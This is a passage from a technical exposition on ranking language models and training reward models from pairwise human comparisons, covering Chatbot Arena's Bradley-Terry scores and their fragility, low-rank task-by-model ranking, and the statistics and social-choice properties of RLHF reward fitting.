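The site at first used Elo ratings, which adjust two models' scores after each vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. In December 2023 its founders switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains the switch by the fit's more stable scores and precise confidence intervals. The fit is also easy to extend. For "style control", Arena adds terms for features such as an answer's length, so that a model gains less from style alone.

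Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that a tie counts as half a win for each model and that the site rescales the fitted scores. A 400-point lead on the new scale corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, as in chess, so one unit of latent score is about 174 points. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, and a 4-point lead means a 50.6% chance.

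In Arena's table of scores, the leader has 1,526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes and the runner-up has 1,522 ± 5 from 20,779. Either could rank anywhere from first to third. The interval widths follow from the curvature of the likelihood. If each of the leader's votes contributes 1/4 to that curvature, the standard error is $\sqrt{4/4{,}273}=0.031$, or 5.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±10.

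The votes are spread unevenly because the site shows the best models and new ones more often, as LMArena's *two year celebration* explains. One model on the leaderboard has 819 votes and an interval of ±21, while another has 194,909 votes and an interval of ±3. Even two models with about 50,000 votes each have different intervals, ±3 and ±5, probably because they differ in how closely their battles link them to the other models, which is what effective resistance measures.

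### Two votes that decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes an analyst would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every subset of votes would take too long, so their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores. A vote has a large effect if its result was surprising and the pairing strongly affects the gap. The method removes the most influential votes, then recalculates the scores to check whether the order has changed. Because of this check, the method reports only real changes, though it can miss some.

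Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. It had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

| Data | Who judged | Removals that change the leader | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
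| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are almost tied. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, for a total curvature of 1,250. Removing a loss in a battle it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.95/1,250 in log-odds, or 0.13 Elo points. Two such removals add 0.26 points, but the confidence interval is about ±10 points. A reader who already treats overlapping intervals as a tie learns little from the change of leader.

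But the intervals do not remove the problem entirely. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by bootstrap intervals, deleting a small number of votes still removed the sole leader from that position in some arenas. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between the top models. The basketball result suggests that careless voting is not the main cause of fragility, since game results do not depend on votes.

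Testing several private versions of a model and publishing only the best can also bias the scores. If ten identical versions each receive 2,000 votes, their scores have standard errors of about 8 points, and the highest score is on average 12 points too high. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a score from anonymous testing remains preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its public release.

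### Too few votes for each task

A single leaderboard averages over all the prompts visitors submit, so its ranking depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the models. Suppose model A leads model B by one unit of score on coding and trails by one unit on creative writing. If 70% of the prompts are about coding and the rest are about creative writing, A wins 59% of the battles and ranks higher. If the proportions are reversed, B ranks higher.

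Arena therefore also publishes rankings by category, but each category has fewer votes. Software and IT services is a large category, with 3,086,586 votes, and its top two models are one point apart. In a smaller category, Arena gives the leader 1,564 ± 25 points from only 605 votes.

An interval of ±5 points takes about 18,500 votes per model. Fitting each of 10 tasks separately for 30 models would take about 2.8 million votes, since each vote involves two models. A new model would need 185,000 votes across the 10 tasks, more than almost any model on the leaderboard has.

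### A score matrix for tasks and models

*Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) combines votes from different tasks by using a score matrix $\Theta$ with a row for each task and a column for each model. Model $m$ beats model $m'$ on task $t$ with probability $\sigma(\Theta_{tm}-\Theta_{tm'})$. Each row sums to zero, and the matrix has low rank $r$. The low rank reflects the idea that a few abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, explain performance on every task, with weights that differ by task.

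A rank-3 matrix for 10 tasks and 30 models has 108 free parameters, compared with 290 without the rank constraint. The reduction is much smaller than for a table of a thousand users, because information can be shared across only 10 tasks.

The theory assumes bounded scores, incoherence, and patterns of comparable strength that are all well above the noise. It also assumes nearly uniform sampling, meaning that each task receives about the same share of the votes, and each pair of models about the same share within a task, up to constant factors. Arena samples new and leading models more often, so the uniform sampling assumption is doubtful in practice.

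### A convex start and small logistic regressions

The algorithm divides the votes at random into three parts and uses a different part at each stage.

1. **Estimate the whole matrix.** With the first part, minimise the negative log-likelihood plus a nuclear-norm penalty, over matrices with centred rows and bounded entries. This is a convex problem.
2. **Extract task features and fit each model.** The $r$ leading singular vectors on the task side give each task $t$ a list of $r$ features, $a_t$. The algorithm limits their size so that no task dominates. With these features fixed, use the second part of the votes to estimate $r$ coefficients, $\ell_u$, for each model $u$.
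3. **Refit each task.** Centre the models' coefficients and hold them fixed. Then use the third part to estimate new features for each task, and multiply the two sets of numbers to get the final scores.

In the second stage, model $u$ has a score of $a_t\cdot\ell_u$ on task $t$. Its opponent $w$ keeps the score $\hat\Theta^{(0)}_{tw}$ from the first stage. If $z$ is 1 for a win by $u$ and 0 for a loss, the coefficients solve

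$$\sum_{\text{votes on }u} a_t\Big[z-\sigma\big(a_t\cdot\ell_u-\hat\Theta^{(0)}_{tw}\big)\Big]=0 .$$

This matches expected wins to observed wins, as usual, but weights both by the task features. Leaving out the opponent's score would overrate a model that happened to face weak opponents.

Suppose there is one feature, with value 0.8 for coding and 0.6 for writing. A model wins 7 of 10 coding battles against an opponent with score 0.5, and 6 of 10 writing battles against one with score −0.2. The equation gives $\ell_u=1.20$, so the model scores 0.96 on coding and 0.72 on writing. Fitting each task separately would give 1.35 and 0.21. Sharing the coefficient fixes the ratio of the two scores at 0.8 to 0.6, which was estimated from the other models' votes.

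Each of these small problems is a logistic regression whose score gap is linear in the unknown coefficients, so it is convex. If the features were also unknown, the gap would contain products of features and coefficients, and the joint problem would be nonconvex, like other factored problems.

Centring matters in the first stage because the arbitrary constant in each task's scores could otherwise add a pattern to the matrix, which the nuclear norm would penalise. In the third stage, centring the coefficients gives a correct measure of how much we can learn about a task from the votes. With one feature and three models whose coefficients are 11, 10 and 9, the squared coefficients sum to 302, but the squares of their pairwise differences (1, 1 and 2) sum to only 6. After centring, the coefficients are 1, 0 and −1, and their squares sum to 2. Multiplying this by the number of models gives 6,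 the sum of the squared differences.

### Error bounds without matching the two solutions

With $n$ votes and $\bar d$ the larger of the numbers of tasks and models, the entrywise error is, with high probability, at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\bar d\,\big(\log(n\bar d)\big)^c}{n}},$$

where $C$ depends on the rank, incoherence, condition number and range of the scores. As with a single list, a task's estimated top $K$ is correct if the gap at the cut-off is more than twice this error. If the gap is smaller, only models within twice the error of the cut-off can be on the wrong side.

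The convex estimate only needs a small average error, so the proof doesn't have to show that the convex and factored likelihood problems have the same solution, which was the obstacle that led Fan and colleagues to use least squares. The small regressions then turn the bound on the average error into a bound for every score. Each stage uses new votes, which makes the earlier estimates independent of the new results but leaves each stage with only a third of the data.

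A site can't use the theorem to work out how many votes it needs. The theorem requires $n$ to be at least a constant times $\bar d(\log(n\bar d))^c$, where $c$ is at least 7 in the proofs. For 30 models, that means about 800 billion votes even if the constant is 1.

### Intervals for score gaps and ranks

To measure uncertainty, Li and colleagues correct the estimated gap between two models on a task using votes that the fit did not include:

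$$\hat\psi=\hat\Theta_{tm}-\hat\Theta_{tm'}+\frac1n\sum_i h_i\big(y_i-\sigma(\hat\eta_i)\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the result of vote $i$, $\hat\eta_i$ is its predicted score gap, and $h_i$ is a weight. The weights come from the inverse of the likelihood's curvature within the tangent space, so votes on other tasks also contribute. The votes are divided into folds and the procedure is repeated so that each vote is used in the correction once. The resulting variance is the smallest possible for regular estimators under the low-rank assumption.

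In a simulation with 50 tasks, 50 models, rank 5 and 16,000 votes, one such gap had a standard error of 0.53. Each model had only about 13 votes per task, so fitting each task separately would give a standard error of about 0.79 even if all the models were evenly matched.

Li and colleagues turn these estimates into rank intervals with a bootstrap, much as Fan and colleagues do. Their method also labels each model as certainly in the top $K$, certainly outside it, or unresolved. In the same simulation, it correctly settled 29% of cases for the top 10, compared with 8% for separate fits. The rank intervals were still wide, covering an average of 36.7 places out of 50.

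The theory for these intervals assumes that the analyst knows how often each task and pair appears. A site can control which models it pairs, but its visitors choose the tasks, so the site would have to estimate the task frequencies.

### Results on simulated and real votes

Li and colleagues compare their method only with separate Bradley-Terry fits for each task. In the simulation with 4,000 votes, 48% of the models in their method's estimated top five did not belong there, against 73% for separate fits. With 32,000 votes, the figures were 17% and 36%. The smaller sample has 80 votes per task, so on average two of the 50 models in each task appear in no votes, and separate fits have no data on them.

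The experiment on real votes used the 30 most frequently compared models in the Arena 140K dataset, which left 81,150 comparisons in 10 categories. It set the rank to 3 and used separate fits to all the votes as the reference ranking. The table gives the share of each estimated top list that was wrong when the methods used only some of the votes.

| Votes used | Top 5, low rank | Top 5, separate | Top 10, low rank | Top 10, separate |
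|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,623 (2%) | 0.577 | 0.654 | 0.411 | 0.477 |
| 4,057 (5%) | 0.463 | 0.528 | 0.311 | 0.376 |
| 8,115 (10%) | 0.364 | 0.427 | 0.251 | 0.296 |
| 16,230 (20%) | 0.294 | 0.333 | 0.205 | 0.233 |
| 40,575 (50%) | 0.221 | 0.198 | 0.144 | 0.134 |

With 10% of the votes, the low-rank method does modestly better than separate fits, getting an average of 1.8 of the top five models wrong instead of 2.1. With half the votes, separate fits do better.

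The reference favours separate fits, especially in the larger samples, because it consists of separate fits to the same votes. The low-rank method also has an advantage, since the researchers chose its rank by looking at the reference matrix, which uses all the votes. A more serious problem is that the comparison doesn't include a single ranking for all tasks as a baseline. In the film and joke data, a single list beat personalised scores when each person had given few answers, so a single ranking might also do well here with 2% of the votes.

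Low rank helped more with the intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the reference places in the top three on every task. With all the votes and one guarantee covering all ten tasks, the low-rank method determined whether the model was in the top 10 in 87% of cases, compared with 61% for separate fits. For mathematics alone, both methods always placed it in the top 10, but the separate fit gave a narrower interval, 6.1 places wide compared with 7.4.

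### What gradient descent would do differently

Gradient descent on the factored likelihood would adjust the task features and the model coefficients together, using all the votes at every step, and could continue until both stopped changing. Li and colleagues' method refits the features and the coefficients only once each. It resembles one round of the alternating algorithm that Park and colleagues used for film preferences, but it starts from a convex solution.

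That starting point supplies both the task features and the opponents' scores. If it is poor, the later stages can correct only some of the errors. In the example with feature values of 0.8 for coding and 0.6 for writing, the first stage might return 1 and 0 instead. The second stage would then ignore all the writing votes, but it could still order the models by their coding results, and the third stage could use that order to recover the writing feature.

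If the first stage returns 0.6 for coding and −0.8 for writing, the method fails. A model with a true coefficient of $s$ scores $0.8s$ on coding and $0.6s$ on writing. With equally informative votes on both tasks, its estimated coefficient is about $0.6(0.8s)-0.8(0.6s)=0$. Every model's estimated coefficient is mostly noise, so the third stage has no useful order. A very strong penalty would produce a first estimate of zero, which contains no features.

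Gradient descent might recover from such a start because it keeps updating the features, but the guarantees of Sankagiri and colleagues and of Cui and Xu also require a start close to the truth. For a matrix of 10 tasks and 30 models, a convex start is safer, since a singular value decomposition of 300 numbers takes almost no time. The factored method needs less computation, but this matters only when the table is much larger, for example with a row for every user or prompt.

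## Fitting one reward model to pooled human comparisons

Arena's votes are used to score a few hundred language models. Developers also use comparisons to train language models, but in training the items being scored are individual answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its standard form in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people, then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the version trained by imitation.

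### The loss for one comparison

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$. If people choose $y_i^+$ over $y_i^-$ in comparison $i$, and the choices are independent, the negative log-likelihood per comparison is

$$L(r)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

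This is the usual reward-model loss. It is the same function as for a tournament, with answers as the items.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A person asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and cautions that positions can change. The person prefers the second answer.

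Suppose a reward model initially assigns a reward of 0.2 to the preferred answer and 0.7 to the other. The gap is −0.5, so the model gives the actual choice a probability of 0.378, and the loss is $-\log 0.378=0.974$. The derivative of the loss is −0.622 with respect to the preferred answer's reward and +0.622 with respect to the other's. A gradient step of size 1 changes the rewards to 0.822 and 0.078, which raises the probability to 0.678 and lowers the loss to 0.389. If the preferred answer had already led by 5, the derivatives would have been only 0.007 in size, and the same step would have barely changed the rewards.

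### Ten thousand separate graphs

If a dataset has 10,000 prompts with two answers each, and people compare each pair once, the comparison graph has 20,000 items in 10,000 separate pieces. In every piece one answer has never lost, so Ford's condition fails, and a separate free reward for each answer would have no finite estimate. The fit would only repeat who won each comparison and could not score a new answer.

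*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Arena, where 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. For 20,000 answers, that is about 198,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, but the dataset has only 10,000.

Collecting more answers per prompt doesn't solve the problem. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, labellers ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. But each prompt still has its own comparison graph, and the top answer in a ranking wins all its comparisons.

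The fit works because all the rewards depend on the same weights. In the simplest version, each answer has a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and its reward is the weighted sum $\eta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. Suppose the two features are correctness and brevity. The Ramaphosa answer has features (1, 0), the Zuma answer has (0, 1), and the weights start at (0.2, 0.7), which gives the rewards in the example. The same gradient step then changes the weights to (0.822, 0.078). On every other prompt, a correct long answer now gets a reward 0.74 higher than a wrong short one, although nobody has compared those answers.

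Real features are the numbers a language model computes internally after reading the prompt and answer, and they have no such names. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. With so many features, scores can again become infinite. If some set of weights puts the winner first in every comparison, doubling those weights always lowers the loss. With 4,096 features and 5,000 comparisons, such weights almost certainly exist even if coin tosses decided the winners, provided the feature differences are in general position (without special alignments). The analyst then needs a penalty or a limit on the weights, as in a tournament with an unbeaten item.

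### A constant for every prompt

The answers to each prompt form a separate part of the comparison graph, so adding a constant $c(x)$ to the rewards of all answers to prompt $x$ does not change the reward difference between any two compared answers. The comparisons therefore contain no information about whether the answers to one prompt are better than those to another.

With fixed features, any that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared, so comparisons cannot determine its weight. In a trained network, differences in reward level between prompts come from the starting weights, the architecture and any penalty. Sharing parameters across prompts puts rewards on a common scale and lets comparisons on one prompt inform the reward gaps between responses to another, but it provides no evidence about each prompt's level.

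This does no harm when the language model only has to choose between answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, the final stage of RLHF maximises the average reward minus $\tau$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. A constant $c(x)$ multiplies all these numbers by the same factor and cancels when they are scaled to sum to 1. But it matters to a developer who discards every answer with a reward below zero, since the constant could decide which prompts lose all their answers. Comparing answers to different prompts would determine the constants. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting such comparisons, though it is less clear what a person means by preferring a good recipe to a mediocre proof.

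### Three levels of convexity

Whether the loss is convex depends on what the fit adjusts.

| What the fit adjusts | Gap between two answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per answer | difference between two unknowns | convex |
| Weights on fixed features | linear in the weights | convex |
| All the weights of a network | nonlinear in the weights | generally not convex |

With fixed features the gap is $\eta\cdot(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'))$, so the fit is a logistic regression on feature differences.

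Developers usually replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number, then train all the weights on small batches of comparisons. The loss may then not be convex in the weights. For example, suppose the reward is $uvz$, where $z$ is an input and $u$ and $v$ are weights in two successive layers. If $z$ is 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-uv})$. This loss is not convex because, as in the earlier one-number example, it is lower at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ than halfway between them.

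Fitting this small network is a factored problem, so some of the earlier theory applies. More generally, suppose one layer multiplies the input features by a matrix $W$ and the next takes a weighted sum with weights $\eta$. The reward then depends only on the product $\beta=W^\top\eta$. The penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\lVert\eta\rVert^2)$ is at least $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert$, with equality for balanced factors, by the same identity as for the nuclear norm. The factored problem therefore has the same minimum value as a convex problem in $\beta$.

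A language model applies nonlinear functions between its layers, so its weights do not combine into a single product of this kind. The comparison of convex and factored solutions relies on that product. Researchers have found convex reformulations for some two-layer networks, but none is known for a full language model trained on comparisons. Fitting the last layer is still a convex problem when the features are frozen, and the data must still cover the relevant directions.

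### What the comparisons must cover

An early guarantee for fixed features comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, that every feature list has length at most $L$ and that the weights have length at most $B$. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and let

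$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_iv_i^\top .$$

For any $\lambda>0$, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\eta$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\eta-\eta^*)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat\eta-\eta^*)}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

If we ignore $\lambda$, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps for the pairs in the dataset. It shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, regardless of how many separate prompts the data contain. The constant $\gamma$ is the curvature $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$ at $x=LB$, which is 0.20 for $LB=1$ and 0.0066 for $LB=5$. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons, $LB=1$ and $C=1$, the bound is about 1.0, while no gap can exceed 2.

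The error on a new pair can be large even when the error on the compared pairs is small. For a new pair with feature difference $v$, the error in the gap can be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$. Suppose the two answers always differ by 1 in correctness but by 1 in brevity in only one comparison in a hundred, with the two differences uncorrelated. The factor is then 1 for a pair that differs only in correctness and 10 for a pair that differs only in brevity. If the compared answers never differ in brevity, the weight on brevity could be anything within the limits.

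Requiring a connected comparison graph is a special case of this coverage condition. If each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for the others, $\Sigma$ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph divided by $n$. If we also treat each comparison as a wire of conductance 1, then $v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$, with the inverse taken on centred scores, is $n$ times the effective resistance between two items. Shared features can provide full coverage even though each prompt has its own separate graph.

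Training a language model makes the problem of poor coverage worse, because it favors answers with high estimated rewards, which tend to be overestimates. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers where choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, for every sample size $n$ above one. They propose subtracting a margin for uncertainty before choosing, so that an answer with an estimate of 1.0 and a margin of 0.1 is chosen over one with an estimate of 1.5 and a margin of 2.0. In the four-answer case, this reduces the loss to order $1/\sqrt n$. Such margins are difficult to compute for a large network, but the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar purpose, since it keeps answers close to the ones people have compared.

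### Guarantees for networks

Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it may not go to zero as the amount of data grows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove the part of the bound that doesn't vanish. They replace the feature differences with differences between the gradients of the two rewards with respect to the network's weights, and require these gradient differences to cover every direction in weight space. They also assume that the network can represent the true reward and that its weights stay within a small enough region.

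The coverage condition excludes ordinary fine-tuning. A network with 7 billion weights has 7 billion directions to cover, and 100,000 comparisons cover at most 100,000 of them. The theorem could apply only to a much smaller network, such as one placed on top of frozen features.

Sun and colleagues study that kind of network. They prove that the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones at a rate that depends on the number of features $d$ and on how smooth the true reward is. For a twice-smooth reward and the most favourable setting of the theorem's other condition, the error bound after $n$ comparisons is proportional to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons with 10 features, and about $10^{308}$ times as many with 4,096. The success of real reward models must therefore depend on structure that the theorem does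 not use. Perhaps only a few combinations of features matter.

The theorem also assumes that training ends with a loss close to the global minimum. Sun and colleagues require only closeness because they consider it unrealistic to expect a network to reach the minimum exactly. Unlike the matrix theorems, this theorem does not establish whether a practical algorithm gets that close.

### Is the right order enough?

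Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need to recover the Bradley-Terry scores. If a developer uses it only to pick the best of several answers, any increasing function of the true reward gives the same choice. They call this property order consistency and propose a simpler method that aims for it. The method labels each answer by whether it won or lost its comparison, trains an ordinary classifier to predict that label from the answer's features alone, and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward.

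In the three-item tournament, A, B and C won 5, 4 and 3 of their eight comparisons, so their log-odds are 0.51, 0 and −0.51. The maximum-likelihood scores were 0.343, 0 and −0.343. The log-odds give the same order but larger gaps. The classifier works here because each item faced each of the others equally often. Since it ignores who the opponent was, it would overrate an answer that faced only weak opponents.

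The experiments covered 6 language models, 2 datasets, 3 ways of sampling answers, 6 levels of label noise, 3 kinds of reward model, 4 amounts of data and 5 random seeds, for a total of 12,960 combinations. Sun and colleagues report that the classifiers were an effective alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss.

However, the final stage of standard RLHF depends on more than the order of the rewards, because the size of a gap affects the answer probabilities. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and $\tau=1$, a reward gap of 1 leads to probabilities of 73% and 27%. Doubling all the rewards preserves their order but changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%. A developer can partly compensate by adjusting $\tau$, but no single $\tau$ undoes a transformation that stretches some gaps more than others.

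### What the loss recovers when the model is wrong

Order consistency assumes that a correct order exists, but there may not be one when a dataset pools many people's comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that minimizing the loss in that case gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in average Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average weights each pair by its share of the data, so the ranking can depend on how often each pair is sampled.

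For example, suppose two thirds of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. With equal sampling, all three answers get the same reward. If the pair $(y_1,y_2)$ appears eight times as often as each of the others, the rewards become 0.28 for $y_1$, 0 for $y_3$ and −0.28 for $y_2$. If $(y_2,y_3)$ is sampled more often instead, $y_2$ comes first and $y_3$ last, even though nobody's preferences have changed. But if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the reward model can represent it, uneven sampling affects only the precision of the estimates.

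Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same cycle to study the choice of features. They split the avoidable loss into an embedding loss, caused by features that do not distinguish some answers, and an agreement cost, caused by preferences that no single score can fit. If the features do not distinguish $y_1$ from $y_3$, the best fit has an avoidable loss of 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three answers, the avoidable loss is still 0.057, but all of it is agreement cost.

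Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can increase the total loss. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, an intermediate number of features often did best. But richer features that retain all the information in the old ones cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because every reward built on the old features is still available. The increase in the experiments must have another cause, such as limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on how the model turns features into rewards. Dong and colleagues also report that training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to find the best compromise.

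### Pooled comparisons as a voting rule

Pooled preferences can lead to a questionable ranking even without a cycle. *Jackpot!* gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the majority's first choice, so it beats each of the other colours 3–2. But if everyone compares every pair, red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. The maximum-likelihood rewards are 0.62 for red, 0.31 for blue and −0.93 for green, so the fitted model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue.

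When every pair is compared equally often, ranking options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) identifies this as the Borda count, a well-studied voting rule from social choice theory. The rule favours options that few people dislike. Its result also depends on which alternatives are present. For example, blue would win if green were removed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner. A developer who samples many similar answers to a prompt could therefore change which answer gets the highest reward.

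The Borda count at least respects unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another always has more wins. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that linear rewards on fixed features can violate unanimity. This holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

The following case applies their construction to six answers with two features each. Everyone compares every pair, with 75% of people using one ranking and 25% using the other.

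| Answer | Features | Place for 75% | Place for 25% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 1.51 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 1.44 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.80 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.72 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.07 |
| c | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the pooled fit gives c′ the lower reward. A linear reward can fit each group's ranking perfectly, with weights such as (1, 3) for the majority and (−1, 0) for the minority. The pooled weights are about (0.71, 0.08). They depend mostly on the many comparisons between answers with very different features, which favour a large weight on the first feature. Since c′ has slightly less of that feature than c, it gets a lower reward. The majority's own ranking correctly places c′ above c, but the pooled fit does not reproduce that ranking.

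The loss is convex and the fit has reached its global minimum, so better optimisation would not help. Giving each answer its own reward would restore the correct order, as would adding a feature that correctly distinguishes c′ from c. Ge and colleagues instead propose a voting rule that chooses among the rankings that linear rewards can produce. It enforces all unanimous preferences and then gives the highest places to answers that win the most pairwise majorities. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing RLHF methods.

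### When only one person labels each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply to such results in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asking why RLHF works well despite them. They point out that developers usually pay only one person to label each pair, so an answer's total wins equal the number of opponents it beats. If one answer has beaten all the others, it has the most wins and gets the highest reward. If the recorded results form a consistent ranking, the fit returns that ranking. Xiao and colleagues prove this for the case where each answer's reward can take any value, not for the linear rewards of Ge and colleagues.

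The guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may not match the majority's views. In the colour example, suppose each pair gets one label from a randomly chosen person. Blue beats red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.6, so it wins both comparisons only 36% of the time. Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the remaining 24% of cases are cycles. A network trained on many similar prompts would average these labels to 60% against 40% again, so it would still produce the Borda ranking even though each pair has only one label.

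Unanimity can also fail under this labelling scheme. If a prompt has only three labels and they form a cycle, all three answers get the same reward, even though the labelling of each pair is trivially unanimous, since each pair has only one label.

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their labels with the majority label before fitting the reward model. If everyone ranks all the responses and each response's reward can be set independently, the fitted rewards respect both unanimity and pairwise majorities. Ge and colleagues show that with linear rewards, fitting to majority labels still respects a pairwise-majority ranking whenever linear rewards can produce it, but can violate unanimity. Majority labels also discard the size of the majority, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one.

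In each case, the pooled fit combines people's preferences by a rule that the developer may not have chosen deliberately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the result depends on who supplies the labels, often contractors who do not represent the public. It lists several methods that make the rule explicit, including personalised rewards, but describes some of this work as preprint-level and not yet settled practice.

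## Reward models for annotators who differ

Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose A with probability 0.02. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 54.8% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons scores A higher by log(0.548/0.452), or 0.19. But the score gap is 2.20 for each annotator in the first group and −3.89 for each in the second, so the average gap across annotators is −0.24, which favors B.

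The two summaries disagree because the logistic function compresses large gaps. The second group's gap is 77% larger than the first group's, but its choice probability is only 20% further from one half.

Both summaries have limitations. The pooled rate predicts how often a random annotator would choose A, but it barely reflects how lopsided each person's choices are. The average gap reflects this, but a gap in log-odds measures consistency, which can differ from strength of feeling. Someone who picks B 98% of the time may care a great deal or may just find the difference easy to see. The average is also sensitive to small changes in extreme probabilities. If the second group chose A with probability 0.05 instead of 0.02, the average gap would be +0.14 and A would be ahead.

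*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes a different rule, which minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with its own best model. If we treat the gaps as rewards and ignore the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, this rule shows A 36% of the time, whatever the sizes of the two groups.

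### What one answer per person can reveal

Before choosing a rule, a developer has to know how preferences vary. A distribution of preferences is identified if data from infinitely many annotators would rule out every other distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues study identification for linear rewards, where each person has their own weights $w$ on known answer features.

With one binary answer per person, the distribution of weights is not identified. Suppose half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has $-w$. Since $\sigma(-x)=1-\sigma(x)$, every pair of responses splits the population exactly 50–50 whatever $w$ is, so a sharply divided population gives the same data as an indifferent one.

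Asking each person to pick a favourite from three answers removes the ambiguity. Let the answers have a single feature with values 1, 0 and −1, and let half the people have weight $b$ and half $-b$. The middle answer's share of first choices is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{b}+e^{-b}},$$

which is 33% for $b=0$, 24% for $b=1$ and 5% for $b=3$. The more divided the people are, the fewer choose the compromise.

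A series expansion shows why this works in general. Let $u=w\cdot v$ be one person's score gap for answers whose features differ by $v$. For small gaps, the chances of choosing the first answer from two, and from three when the other two have the same features, are

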